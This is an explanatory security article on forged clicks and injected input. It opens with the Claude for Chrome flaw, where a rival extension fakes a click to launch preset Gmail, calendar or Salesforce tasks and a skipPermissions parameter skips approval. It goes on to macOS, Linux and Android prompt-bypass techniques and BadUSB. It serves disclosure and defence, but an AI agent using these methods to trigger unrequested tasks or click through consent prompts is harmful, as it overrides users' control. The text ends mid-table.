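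The flaw was left over from an earlier one, which the security company LayerX had reported in April and named ClaudeBleed. The extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai without checking whether the script came from Anthropic or another extension. According to Shrivastava in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*, LayerX said it had used the earlier flaw to send email through Gmail and extract code from private GitHub repositories, among other things. In May Anthropic stopped the extension from accepting arbitrary text from the page and limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks, each with its own identifier.

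The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, gives the fullest account of what remained. Three of the nine tasks are practice prompts for new users. Three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three work with the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. An attack on them takes four steps:

1. Another extension, with a content script that can run on claude.ai, adds an element named claude-onboarding-button to the page and attaches the identifier of one of the nine tasks.
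2. It dispatches a scripted click on that element.
3. Claude for Chrome's content script, which listens for clicks on an element with that name, reads the identifier and finds it on the list.
4. The content script tells the rest of the extension to open the side panel with the matching prompt loaded.

Manifold triggered this with six lines of JavaScript. In its logs, the click's isTrusted property was false, so Chrome had correctly marked the event as synthetic, but Claude for Chrome had not checked the property.

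The attacker must first get an extension that can run scripts on claude.ai onto the user's computer, or take over one already there. An extension with access to every site could do much of the damage without Claude, since it could read Gmail's page directly. The flaw matters most when the extension can access claude.ai but not Gmail, because it then lets the extension reach accounts that Chrome's permissions would otherwise block. The Hacker News reports that LayerX called ClaudeBleed a "confused-deputy problem", a term that also fits the forged click and usually describes a program that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party.

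In the default mode, "ask before acting", the task appeared in the panel and the user had to approve it before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw in this mode 7.7 out of 10 ("high") on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. If the user had chosen "Act without asking", the task ran at once with no prompt, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6 ("critical").

The approval box is a better barrier than the button on claude.ai because it belongs to the extension's own panel, and Chrome doesn't let one extension's content scripts run in another extension's pages. It still depends on the user noticing that nobody asked for the task. LayerX had already described "approval looping", in which repeated requests for approval might weaken this safeguard.

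Reports differ on how much an attacker could do. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) treats the forged click as part of ClaudeBleed and warns that a malicious extension could have Claude send emails in the user's name. The original flaw allowed this, but after May an attacker could only choose among nine prompts that Anthropic had written. Those prompts could still do harm. According to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* (2026), one had Claude find promotional messages in the inbox and click their unsubscribe links, and another could change sales leads in Salesforce.

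Manifold found a second weakness. If the side panel's address contained `skipPermissions=true`, the panel started in a mode that skipped every permission check, and a red warning appeared only once that mode was running. Only Claude for Chrome could build such an address, but if a later bug let a web page or another extension supply one, an attacker could combine it with the forged click and avoid the approval box even in the default mode. Manifold recommended that the panel always start in the asking mode, whatever its address contains.

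To block the forged click, Manifold proposed putting the one-line check shown earlier at the top of the handler. This would stop the six-line attack, but probably not a patient attacker. An extension that can add the button to the page can also use it for clickjacking, by making it transparent and stretching it over something the user is likely to press. The browser would then dispatch the user's click on the hidden button as a trusted event. The check is still worth having, because clickjacking takes more work than a scripted click and the attacker has to wait for the user.

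Manifold reported both problems to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the forged click was covered by the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix", and that the skipPermissions address was not a vulnerability because only the extension set it, for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. By 9 June, Anthropic had marked the internal report meant to cover the fix as resolved. But Manifold examined version 1.0.80 on 7 July, eight releases after the one it first tested, and found the relevant code identical byte for byte. The Hacker News unpacked the same version and confirmed that the check was missing. By 14 July, Anthropic had not published an advisory or a reply.

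Anthropic announced the general release of its Claude in Chrome extension on 26 August, after a beta open to every paying subscriber, according to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that Claude now approves actions automatically when it judges them safe, unless the user switches this off. A classifier, a separate model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. Clubic's *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets* presents this as a response to the July findings, and adds that purchases and sharing personal data still need the user's explicit permission. Neither Anthropic nor Clubic mentions a change to the click handler.

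If the handler is unchanged, the classifier may not help much against a forged click. It compares Claude's actions with the user's request, but this attack forges the request, so reading the inbox would match the Gmail prompt in the panel. Automatic approval could increase the risk, because the old default required a person to approve the task first. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against its Opus 5 model with all the new safeguards on, but those tests used instructions hidden in web pages, emails and documents. They don't show what happens when an attacker starts the task through the extension's own button.

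Other Anthropic products have also treated control of claude.ai as proof that a request came from the user. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, which sends work from a phone or browser to the Claude program on a computer. An extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer or another signed in to the same account. Adding an isTrusted check to one button wouldn't have prevented this. A safer design would have the user start or confirm each task in a window that scripts on claude.ai can't reach, such as the Claude extension's own panel.

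## Keeping synthetic clicks off permission prompts on macOS

macOS displays permission prompts in a separate process, so the program asking for access can't change the prompt or call its code. To stop that program from clicking "Allow" with a synthetic click, Apple protected certain prompts in High Sierra and restricted which programs could generate clicks at all in Mojave. Patrick Wardle, the security researcher behind Objective-See, bypassed both defences. Two of his attacks worked because macOS converted a program's event into a new one and recorded macOS as the sender.

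### How malware pressed the button

DevilRobber, Genieo and FruitFly, the Mac malware described earlier, used two methods. Wardle showed in *The Mouse is mightier than the sword* (2018) that DevilRobber relied on AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling one program from another. A script can name a button in another program's window and have macOS press it, without knowing its position on the screen. DevilRobber started a command that dumps the keychain and meanwhile ran its clicking script 300 times, presumably to catch each prompt as it appeared.

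Genieo and FruitFly posted clicks through Core Graphics, the framework Mac programs use to post mouse and keyboard events. A posted click goes to a screen position, which Genieo's code calculated and FruitFly's remote operator chose.

Other software avoided the prompt altogether. Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), the macOS system that manages these permissions, records the user's privacy decisions in a database. Dropbox's installer added its own entry, which gave it control over other programs without the usual prompt. The ColdRoot malware did the same after tricking the user into typing a password. Apple then placed the database under System Integrity Protection, which stops even root from changing protected files. Blocking synthetic clicks would have achieved little if malware could still grant itself permission by editing the database.

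### What High Sierra checked

Apple was trying to protect keychain prompts from synthetic clicks by October 2015. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2015-5943* (2015), SecurityAgent, the process that displays those prompts, did not block these clicks before OS X 10.11.1. By High Sierra, released in 2017, Apple had several checks in place, with a different one for each method of generating clicks.

If a program used AppleScript to click, the TCC process checked whether the user had given it "assistive access", the permission to control other programs. Without it, the click failed with an error. If a program posted a Core Graphics event at a protected prompt, the window server checked with the kernel whether the sender had the hid-control entitlement, a right written into a program's code signature, and blocked the event if the sender lacked it.

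Some prompts also checked the process number that macOS records as an event's source. Events from a real mouse have the number 0, which stands for the system itself. Objective-See found this check on the prompt for approving a kernel extension, which is code that runs inside the kernel. When a test program clicked "Allow", macOS dropped the mouse press and logged that the sender's number "isn't 0 or self".

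Accepting events from "self" does no harm, because code running inside the prompt's process can approve the request without a click. Accepting 0 was riskier, because macOS also puts 0 on events it generates itself.

These checks covered only prompts that Apple considered relevant to the system's security. Apple had overlooked some of its own, including the location and contacts prompts mentioned earlier, and the checks did not cover alerts from other companies' security products. A public demonstration program called Unsecure looked for alerts from two such products, Little Snitch and Little Flocker, and clicked at a fixed distance from the corner of the alert window.

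Developers of security products therefore had to write checks of their own, using fields that macOS attaches to each event. Unlike the injected flag on Windows, these fields reach a program's ordinary click handler. Wardle's own tool, BlockBlock, accepts a click if any of the following is true:

- the source process is number 0;
- the process runs as root or as the system account that handles input devices;
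- Apple signed the program that sent the event.

The last exception is broad. AppleScript runs through Apple-signed programs, so a script might be able to use one to send a click that BlockBlock accepts.

Little Snitch checks an event's source state as well as its process number. A state of 1 means the event belongs to the hardware input system, and Little Snitch accepts it. Otherwise, it treats the event as simulated unless it came from Little Snitch itself or from one of two Apple screen-sharing programs. The screen-sharing exception lets someone answer the alert from another computer, so whoever controls the session can answer it.

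### Clicks that macOS made on a program's behalf

Wardle's first attack used Mouse Keys, an accessibility feature for people who can't use a mouse. It lets them move the pointer and click with keys on the keyboard, and pressing 5 on the numeric keypad produces a click. The attack needed no special privileges:

1. The program opened the Mouse Keys page in System Preferences and posted a click on the checkbox that turns the feature on. Apple had not protected that checkbox.
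2. It caused a prompt to appear, for example by asking for the contents of the keychain.
3. It moved the pointer over "Allow".
4. It used AppleScript to press keypad 5.
5. macOS converted the keystroke into a mouse click and recorded itself as the source, so the prompt accepted it.

The program never sent a click to the prompt, so the check on the click's sender found nothing wrong. eWeek's *Apple Updates macOS High Sierra With Patches for Two Critical Flaws* reports that on 25 September 2017 Wardle released a video of the attack. Apple fixed the flaw, CVE-2017-7150, "by requiring the user password when prompting for keychain access", according to its advisory archived on the Full Disclosure mailing list.

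Requiring a password protects a prompt even when the system can't distinguish synthetic clicks from hardware clicks, because a program that can click a button can't necessarily supply the password. But users would find it tiresome to type a password at every prompt, and Apple left some prompts with only a button.

Wardle found the next flaw by accident while testing Apple's patch. A normal click is a press followed by a release. He copied the line of code for the press and forgot to change it, so his program sent two presses. macOS should probably have ignored the second press, but it converted it into a release and recorded process 0 as the source. The resulting click could approve a kernel extension on a fully patched High Sierra system.

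Even before Apple introduced the approval prompt, only root could load a kernel extension, and Apple had to have approved the developer's certificate. Apple added the prompt because an attacker with root access could get around these protections by loading another company's signed but faulty driver and exploiting the fault to run code in the kernel. The doubled press had worked ever since the prompt appeared, so Wardle concluded that the prompt had "NEVER been secure".

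In both attacks, the process number identified what had created the final event, but the permission check should have depended on whose action led to it. Software often loses track of the original source when it converts one event into another. To preserve it, the system would have to copy the original event's source to the new one. A click that Mouse Keys makes from a physical key press would then count as the user's, and one made from a posted keystroke would count as the posting program's. Rejecting all Mouse Keys clicks would have been easier, but people who depend on the feature could then no longer answer the prompts.

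macOS kept some trace of the doubled press's origin. Wardle's monitoring tool showed that the release had process number 0, but its source state was also 0, the value he found on synthetic events. A prompt that checked both fields could have rejected it. By the same reasoning, Little Snitch would probably have caught this click, and BlockBlock would have let it through. Wardle's *A Subtle Code-Signing Issue* later suggested, with a question mark, that the source state could be used to detect synthetic clicks however they were produced. This is a reasonable second check, but he didn't show that the value stays the same through every conversion macOS performs.

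Protections can't rely on the user noticing the pointer move by itself and press "Allow". Wardle's demonstrations hid this by setting the screen's brightness to zero, which makes the display look switched off but leaves windows active. The program could wait to do this until nobody had touched the Mac for a minute, or until macOS sent a notification that the display was about to sleep.

### Mojave's rule and the applications exempted from it

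Mojave, released in 2018, added prompts for the camera, the microphone, messages and much else, so a program that could click through them would have gained more than before. Mojave also required the user to approve any program that sent synthetic events, whether through AppleScript or Core Graphics and whichever window they targeted. This made the missing protection on the location prompt much less important.

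Apple let some existing applications post clicks without the user's approval so that they would keep working. A list stored with the system identified each one by its name, version and signing certificate. One entry covered versions of the media player VLC before 3.1.

In 2019 Wardle found that macOS did not properly check whether a program was the one on the list. Apple's signature-verification function can check a program's executable code, the other files packaged with it, and whether its identity matches a given description, but TCC skipped the first two checks. An attacker could therefore alter a listed application, and macOS would still accept it because its name and certificate matched.

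VLC made this particularly easy because it loads any plugin in its plugin folder. Wardle added one that posted a click, and TCC still reported that VLC met the requirement. The user didn't even need to have VLC installed, because an attacker could bring an altered copy and run it in the background, Wardle told The Hacker News in 2019.

SecurityWeek's *Hackers Can Bypass macOS Security Features With Synthetic Clicks* (2019) notes that the attacker must already be running code on the Mac but needs no special privileges. The flaw still matters because permission prompts are meant to restrain programs that are already running. Apple confirmed receiving Wardle's report. In his slides, Wardle wrote that the bug had "already been mitigated" but didn't explain how.

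A system that approves programs instead of individual clicks must identify those programs reliably. A full signature check would have detected a plugin added to VLC's package, because that changes the signed contents. It might not detect code that an intact application loads from elsewhere. If an approved program runs other people's plugins or scripts, that code may be able to use the program's permission to click.

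### What the Accessibility permission grants

For most of the years since Mojave, users have given this approval through a setting called Accessibility. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* explains that an alert appears when a program first tries to control the Mac, and the user must then turn on the permission in the privacy settings. Elsewhere, Apple says the setting lets users' programs "run scripts and system commands to control their Mac".

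The setting actually combined two privileges. An Apple support engineer who signs as Quinn explained this in *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post* (2026), a thread on Apple's developer forum:

| Privilege | What it allows | Where it appeared in the settings |
|---|---|---|
| PostEvent | Posting keystrokes and clicks | Accessibility |
| Accessibility | Many things, including examining other programs' windows and controls | Accessibility |
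| ListenEvent | Monitoring keystrokes and clicks throughout the system | Input Monitoring |

The developer who started the thread had written a clipboard manager that posts the keyboard shortcut for "paste" when the user picks an item. It needed only PostEvent, but its users had to approve it under the same heading as a screen reader. Apple's App Store reviewers also rejected it twice for using accessibility features for a purpose other than accessibility. Quinn agreed that the shared heading was confusing.

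A program with only PostEvent can type and click but can't use the accessibility interfaces to read the names of buttons in another program's window. To press "Allow", it would have to know or guess the button's position, which makes an attack less reliable. Genieo and Unsecure both succeeded by working out a position from the prompt's window.

A program can call CGPreflightPostEventAccess to check whether it may post events, and CGRequestPostEventAccess to ask for permission. Quinn recommends the pair in *Programmatically press "delete" or "cmd + v" in sandboxed app*. He says explicit user approval began with macOS 10.15, a year after Mojave, but adds that when he last looked into this, it was for monitoring input, not posting it. The PostEvent permission also works inside the App Sandbox, which otherwise restricts what a Mac program can reach, so a sandboxed program that has it can act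 on other programs through their windows.

Apple expanded the setting in macOS 27, released in September 2026, and renamed it "Device Control and Data Access". In version 27.2, it gives a clipboard manager far more access than it needs. According to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, the setting lets a program read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other programs.

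Apple also made it harder to grant the permission without asking the user. An organisation's administrators could previously silently give a program Accessibility access by installing a profile. For macOS 27, Apple deprecated this method and offers a consent prompt showing the organisation's name and reason for asking. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, another thread on Apple's forum, makers of workplace security and monitoring software objected that employees could now refuse. Quinn replied, "We really want the user to be in control here."

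The developers in that thread reported different results as Apple revised the test versions. By the end, one found that the old profile still granted access but that users could turn that access off, except for command-line programs, where the switch was locked on. In an earlier test version, another had found that after a user switched the permission off and on again, macOS reported that the program had access, but the program's calls did nothing. Quinn said Apple was still working on related bugs. A program that depends on this permission should therefore check that its actions take effect, as well as checking whether macOS reports that it has access.

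### Limiting an approved program to certain applications

Apple announced a further change on 16 November 2026. The second test version of macOS 27.3 splits the single setting in two. "Accessibility" is for assistive technology, and "System & App Protection Override" is for automation tools and other programs that control applications. Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026) reports that Apple had warned developers in October that the risks of broad permissions grow as AI agents act more autonomously.

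The second setting lets the user choose which applications a tool may control, and whether macOS should always allow control of each one or ask every time. For example, a user could let an agent operate Mail but not Messages. An indicator appears in the menu bar while one program is controlling another. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that early testers complained they can't dismiss it, even for a window manager they have already approved. The indicator may be of limited use to people who run such a tool all day, because it stays on whether or not anything is wrong.

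Restricting a program to named applications could greatly reduce the damage if someone hijacks it. But the change applies only to new requests, so a program that already has broad access keeps that access until the user revokes it. Developers of assistive technology can also apply for an entitlement that preserves the old behaviour in new installations, and Apple lets products it already knows about keep that behaviour without the entitlement. As in 2018, Apple is exempting some existing software from a stricter rule, and the exemption will be only as secure as the check that identifies the software.

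### What Apple does not document

Apple does not document which of its permission prompts, if any, reject a click from a program that the user has approved. This is the most important gap for anyone judging whether a prompt protects against a hijacked program, including a computer-use agent with the Accessibility permission. High Sierra's kernel-extension prompt checked the source of the click itself, and later versions of macOS may still do this on some prompts. Wardle's published tests stop in 2019, so they don't show how current versions behave.

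N-able's *macOS security settings* tells customers that an administrator must configure its remote-support product's access at the Mac, not remotely. This is only a slight hint that the settings window rejects clicks from remote-control software, since it might equally mean that the product can't click anything until it has permission.

Apple also doesn't say whether a click made by Mouse Keys or another conversion now keeps the source of the original event, or promise that the process number and source state are reliable enough for a security check. It hasn't explained how the limits in macOS 27.3 apply to posted clicks either. A click posted at a screen position goes to whichever window is there, so macOS would have to identify the receiving application before deciding whether to allow the click. If that window is a permission prompt, the decision depends on whether macOS treats the prompt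 as part of the permitted application or as separate. The same problem affects the option to ask every time, which gives no protection if the program can click the resulting prompt.

Until Apple documents how macOS handles these cases, the only way to find out is to test each prompt on each relevant version. The test program needs the user's permission, since a blocked click from an unapproved program shows only that Mojave's general rule still works. It should try AppleScript, posted events, and posting the keypad keystroke with Mouse Keys turned on, because a prompt that rejects a direct click may still accept one that macOS generates from a keystroke. If any of these methods works, a click isn't enough to stop that program, and the prompt should require something the program can't supply, such as a password or a fingerprint.

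## Checking and restricting injected input on Linux and Android

Linux has two window systems, X11 and the newer Wayland. X11 lets any connected program create synthetic input and marks some of it. Wayland gives ordinary programs no general way to create input, but if a program gets permission, other applications receive its events without a mark. Android uses the Linux kernel but has its own input system, which both restricts injection and marks injected events.

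### What X11 marks and what it lets through

An X11 program can forge an event by filling in an event record and calling XSendEvent, which asks the X server to deliver the record to a chosen window. According to Arch Linux's manual page, the server doesn't check the record's contents, but it always sets the send_event field to True, and the sender can't clear it. The receiving program has to check this field. O'Reilly's *8.4 Sending Events* warns that otherwise sent events and real ones "will appear the same to your application".

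By default, the terminal program xterm discards any key or button event with send_event set. People type commands into xterm, so a forged keystroke there could delete files or start a program. Users can turn this protection off with the allowSendEvents setting, but according to xterm's manual, doing so creates a very large security hole.

However, X11's XTEST extension, made for testing, can simulate key presses, button presses and pointer movements without the mark. The *XTEST Extension Protocol* describes the result as "almost as if a cooperative user" had used the device. The server chooses the target window as it would for a real keyboard and leaves send_event false, so xterm accepts the keystroke.

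When a user of the automation tool xdotool names a window to type into, xdotool calls XSendEvent, and xterm ignores the text. If the user doesn't name a window, xdotool uses XTEST to type into the active one, and if that is xterm, it runs the command. An attacker therefore only needs to bring xterm to the front before using XTEST. Windows does the reverse, flagging SendInput events but not posted messages.

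A program can get a little more information from the newer X Input extension, which reports a source device for each event. Current X servers normally attribute XTEST events to devices with names such as "Virtual core XTEST keyboard". But XTEST also lets the caller choose which device the fake input appears to come from, so a different name doesn't prove that the event came from hardware.

### Wayland's permission dialog

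Under Wayland, a program called the compositor draws the windows and passes input to them. Wayland's core protocol has no request for creating input, which broke tools such as xdotool and Synergy, a program for sharing one keyboard between computers. In a 2020 message quoted in *RFC* (Ådahl, 2020), Peter Hutterer proposed a library called libei to make such tools work again. According to the project's readme, in a copy hosted by Hyprland (2020), XTEST offers "neither separation, distinction nor control".

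A remote-control program can now get access in four steps:

1. It asks the RemoteDesktop portal, a service outside the program, for a session and specifies whether it needs a keyboard, a pointer or a touchscreen.
2. The desktop shows a permission dialog, and the user approves or refuses.
3. The portal gives the program a connection to the compositor.
4. The program sends events through libei, and the compositor decides whether to accept them.

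The compositor usually feeds accepted events into the same path as input from physical devices. The *EI Protocol documentation* says they are "indistinguishable from real devices" to the applications that receive them. The compositor itself can still distinguish them, which, according to an older copy of the documentation, lets it control which events a program may emulate and when. For example, a compositor could reject emulated clicks on its own permission dialogs. A password manager running under Wayland can't do the same, because it can't tell which clicks were emulated.

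The dialog creates a problem for assistive technology. In *Using libei to support accessibility functionality on Wayland*, a contributor pointed out that a screen reader has to work without showing a prompt each time, especially as the prompt may not be fully accessible. The portal can now remember an approval until the user revokes it, but someone still has to answer the first prompt, possibly before the screen reader can help.

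Support also varies by compositor. The project's *Tracking issue for portal support* lists the work as merged in GNOME's compositor but "not planned" in wlroots, a library that several other compositors use, though that entry may be out of date. Sway, which uses wlroots, has a separate virtual-keyboard protocol that lets a program type without any dialog. Whether Wayland keeps synthetic input out therefore depends on the compositor and its configuration.

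### Creating a device with uinput

Both window systems get their input from the kernel, whose uinput interface lets a program act as an input device. The program opens the file /dev/uinput, lists the keys and buttons its device will have, and chooses the device's name and its vendor and product numbers. The kernel then creates the device and turns whatever the program writes to the file into evdev events, like those from a USB keyboard. X11 doesn't set send_event on these events, and they don't pass through Wayland's portal.

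Software needs a kernel driver to create a virtual input device on Windows, but on Linux it needs only write access to one file, `/dev/uinput`. Root normally has that access and ordinary users don't, but an administrator or an installed package can grant it to them. For example, Steam's device rules give access to whoever is logged in at the machine, so that Steam can present one game controller as another. Any program running as that user can then also create a virtual keyboard.

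The kernel lists uinput devices as virtual devices under /sys/devices/virtual. An administrator can look there, or check who can write to /dev/uinput. These checks are more useful for auditing a computer than for judging a single click, because a Wayland application doesn't learn which device file the click came from.

### Who may inject events on Android

Android's injectInputEvent function can send touches and keystrokes to any window. The caller needs the INJECT_EVENTS permission, according to the copy of Android's source code kept by AICP, a customised version of the system. Android grants this permission to software signed with the system's key, and an ordinary app can't obtain it by asking the user. The debugging shell also has it, which lets a developer tap a phone's screen from a computer.

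Android's InputDispatcher, which delivers events to apps, gives injected events the device ID −1, whatever ID the caller supplied. *Ensure injected device has id = -1* added a test for this "to prevent misrepresentation of physical hardware".

An app still can't treat −1 as a sign of malware, because a real button press can also produce an injected event. According to a comment in Android's InputDispatcher code, the navigation bar injects a Back key event when the user presses an on-screen Back button. The change that introduced Android's internal "trusted" label, *Fix an event injection bug when the policy is bypassed*, applies it to both attached devices and approved injectors, so a trusted event may still have been injected.

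### How accessibility services act

An accessibility service is an app that the user has allowed to read the screen and operate other apps. It can press a button in two ways.

An Android accessibility service can dispatch a gesture by supplying a path across the screen, a start time and a duration, which Android turns into touch events. A tap is a very short gesture that stays in one place. The service can also find a button in Android's description of the screen and request the "click" action. The app then runs the button's click handler without receiving a touch event, so a check on touch events can't detect the click.

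Gestures were hard to label because accessibility features also handle the user's own touches. When these features need to filter input, InputDispatcher sends every event to the filter before any app receives it, and the filter then injects the event again. Ordinary touches and game-controller presses therefore had the device ID −1. OmniROM's *Use the injected device id for events that are a11y trusted*, a copy of an Android change, lets unmodified events keep their original ID and assigns −2 to events from accessibility features.

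OmniROM's *Set FLAG_IS_ACCESSIBILITY_EVENT for events injected from accessibility* shows that they soon replaced this with a flag. Every event that passes through the filter now keeps its supplied ID, and Android sets 0x800 in the event's flags if accessibility created or changed it. A gesture can therefore have an ID other than −1, so an app has to check the flag as well as the ID. The e Foundation's copy of Android lists the flag's name among the interfaces for testing, so an app developer may have to write 0x800 instead of the name.

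### What a verified event vouches for

An app can pass an event to InputManager.verifyInputEvent, which returns either a verified copy or null. The code checks for something narrower than real input, despite the method's name.

When InputDispatcher delivers a key event or a touch, it computes a signature over some of the event's fields with a secret key and attaches it. When an app asks for verification, InputDispatcher computes the signature again from the event it was given and compares the two. If they match, the app receives a VerifiedInputEvent containing only the fields that the signature covers. Android's *Add verifyInputEvent api to InputDispatcher* defines them:

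- for every event, its type, device ID, time, kind of source and display;
- for a key, also the action, key code, scan code, modifier keys, repeat count, time of the initial press and certain flags;
- for a touch, also the position of the first pointer, the action, the buttons and modifier keys, the time of the initial press and certain flags.

Android later added the accessibility flag to the flags it signs. If an app removes this flag from an event and passes the event on, the signature no longer matches.

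Verification thus confirms that InputDispatcher delivered an event with these values. Injected events also pass, because InputDispatcher signs them like any others and the signed fields don't include whether an event was injected. A verified event, like a trusted event in a browser, can therefore be synthetic. InputDispatcher does sign the device ID, so an app can verify an injected event and then see that its ID is −1.

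The source code leads to these results:

| Event | Result of verification | Device ID | Accessibility flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First finger touches the screen | Verified | The touchscreen's | Clear |
| Finger moves, or a second finger touches | Null | The touchscreen's | Clear |
| Tap from software with INJECT_EVENTS | Verified | −1 | Clear |
| Tap from an accessibility gesture | Verified | As supplied by accessibility | Set |
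| Tap from a device made with uinput | Verified | That device's own | Clear |
| Event built by code inside the app | Null | Whatever the code chose | Whatever the code chose |
| Click action from an accessibility service | No event to verify | None | None |

Android uses uinput to create virtual input devices. Apps can't normally do this, but the system, the debugging shell, and software on a rooted phone can.

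A null result is weak evidence of forgery. InputDispatcher doesn't sign finger movements because they belong to a press and release that it does sign. It also doesn't sign a second finger's touch, which has a separate action code. According to the function's description in AICP's copy, null can occur "for a number of reasons during normal operation". An app should therefore verify the first touch or the final release, and not reject a whole gesture because one event in the middle fails verification.

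Verification also doesn't prevent replay. The code keeps no list of events it has already checked, so an old event with its original time should pass again. Code that receives events from another app should compare the event's time with the current time and reject duplicates. The function is probably most useful in this situation, when one app reports that the user tapped and another needs evidence of the tap. According to Google's page on *VerifiedMotionEvent*, most applications don't need it.

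An app that wants to accept only unmodified input from a device could use this test on a key event or a first touch:

```
VerifiedInputEvent v = inputManager.verifyInputEvent(event);
boolean accessibility = (event.getFlags() & 0x800) != 0;
boolean accept = v != null
        && v.getDeviceId() != -1
        && !accessibility;
```

This would also refuse people who operate the phone through switches or speech, and it could refuse some taps made with a screen reader.

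### Hiding sensitive views

Since Android 14, a developer can avoid part of that problem by marking a view, such as a button or text field, as accessibility-data-sensitive. Android then hides the view from accessibility services unless their developers have declared them to be tools for disabled people. A screen reader can still read and press a "Send money" button marked this way, but an automation app can't find it.

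Hiding a view from an accessibility service prevents the service from requesting a click on it, but the service can still send a gesture to a screen position and may be able to guess where the button is. Newer Android source code includes a check that drops touches on sensitive views if they come from a service that isn't declared as an accessibility tool. Developers need to test whether the phones they support have this check.

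The protection also depends on each app's declaration of whether it is an accessibility tool being accurate. Google checks this declaration for apps in its Play Store, but a malicious app from elsewhere can falsely declare that it is one.

### Herodotus and the restrictions on accessibility

In October 2025, the security company ThreatFabric described Herodotus, a banking trojan distributed outside the Play Store and used in Italy and Brazil. Victims probably reached a small installer app through a link in a text message. The app installed the trojan and opened the accessibility settings for the victim to switch the trojan on. Herodotus then covered the screen with a fake loading page while it gave itself further permissions.

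From then on, the trojan could show a fake login page over a banking app and read the codes the bank sent by text message. Its operator could also tap, swipe, type and press Back remotely. A banking app that checked the accessibility flag could have recognised the trojan's taps if they were sent as gestures, but not clicks requested as accessibility actions. The check also would not have protected a password the victim typed into the fake page.

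Victims grant the accessibility permission themselves, so Google has been making it harder to grant. Android 13 made users find and change another setting before they could enable accessibility access for many apps installed from outside a store. The installer for Herodotus was designed to get around this by installing the trojan the way an app store would. Android 16 also blocks users from granting the access during certain phone calls, because scammers talk victims through the steps.

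In early 2026, test versions of Android 17 tightened these restrictions for people who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional mode for users at higher risk of attack. In this mode, only apps that declare themselves accessibility tools can use the accessibility interface, and other apps lose any access they already have. Advanced Protection also blocks apps from unknown sources, which makes it harder to install a trojan that falsely declares itself an accessibility tool.

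Google counts screen readers, switch controls, voice input and Braille software as accessibility tools. It doesn't count automation apps, launchers or password managers, even though a disabled person may depend on one. Somebody with a tremor might use an automation app to replace a series of small taps. A disabled journalist who fears being hacked may have to choose between that app and the protection. The Android 13 rule burdens people less, but it adds steps for anyone whose assistive software isn't in a store, and those steps can be hard to do without the software.

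### Marking input or restricting who creates it

The routes described above differ in who may use them and in what the receiving program can find out:

| Route | Who may use it | Mark visible to the receiving program |
|---|---|---|
| XSendEvent | Any connected X11 program | send_event is True |
| XTEST | Usually any connected X11 program | None in the ordinary event; possibly the device name |
| libei through the portal | Programs the user approves | None |
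| uinput on Linux | Root, and users given access to the file | None in the ordinary event |
| INJECT_EVENTS on Android | System software and the debugging shell | Device ID −1 |
| Accessibility gesture on Android | Services the user enables | The accessibility flag |

Marking synthetic input gives little protection if an attacker can inject input by a route that leaves it unmarked. As long as any X11 program can do this through XTEST, xterm's check protects it mainly from careless or limited attacks.

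Restricting which programs can inject input protects even old applications whose developers never considered forged input. The restriction fails if a user is tricked into approving a malicious program, as with Herodotus, or if an attacker takes over an approved one. Under Wayland, the receiving application then has no defence, because it can't distinguish the approved program's clicks from the user's.

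Android's combination of checking and restricting injected input is stronger than either approach alone. The device ID −1 is informative because ordinary apps have no other way to inject events that would let them choose their own ID. The accessibility flag lets a banking app reject an injected tap that confirms a transfer, even if the user enabled the service that sent it. However, the flag doesn't identify the service, so an app that refuses all flagged taps blocks screen readers as well as trojans. An app that makes exceptions for declared accessibility tools has to rely on the declaration being true.

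A developer usually can't change who may inject input on a user's device, so in practice they can only decide how to use the existing marks on injected input. On Android, it makes sense to mark sensitive views first, because declared assistive tools will still work, and to respond to the accessibility flag with another check, such as a fingerprint, before refusing the action outright. An X11 program can discard sent events, as xterm does, with little downside. A Wayland application has no mark to check, so when it needs the user to confirm an action, it has to ask for something that an approved remote-control program can't supply by clicking.

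## What hardware input does not prove about a person

The checks described so far are meant to detect whether a device sent an event. Even a check that no software could bypass might give the wrong answer about whether a person acted, because a device can send input when nobody has touched it, and a person can act through software.

### Errors in both directions

The best-known way to produce hardware input without a person is BadUSB, which security researchers Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell demonstrated at the Black Hat conference in August 2014. A USB stick contains a controller chip that runs its own software. According to the talk's abstract, *BadUSB* (Black Hat, 2014), an attacker can reprogram a stick to pose as other kinds of device. Dark Reading's *When Good USB Devices Go Bad* reports that an altered device can act as a keyboard, and that the pair needed less than two months to work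 out and alter the chip's software.

The computer then receives the stick's keystrokes through its ordinary keyboard driver. The stick could also store files normally for a week and then become a keyboard for a few seconds, because a USB device can "deregister and register again as a different device", as Nohl explained according to SC Magazine's *Black Hat 2014* (2014). A stick that only types can't see the screen, so it is better suited to entering a fixed series of commands than to finding a button on a prompt.

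A virtual device driver has the same effect without any hardware. A network-operated keyboard switch also has this effect. It plugs into the computer as a keyboard and turns what it receives from the network into keystrokes. Administrators use such switches to repair servers in other buildings, but a script can also send keystrokes through them.

A check can also make the opposite error and report synthetic input when a person acted. This happens with dictation, on-screen keyboards, remote support and switch control, in which someone who can reliably make only one movement presses a single button when the software highlights the item they want.

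| | A person acted | Nobody acted |
|---|---|---|
| **The check reports hardware** | Someone presses a key or clicks a mouse | A reprogrammed USB stick types commands; a virtual device sends a click; a script types through a networked keyboard switch |
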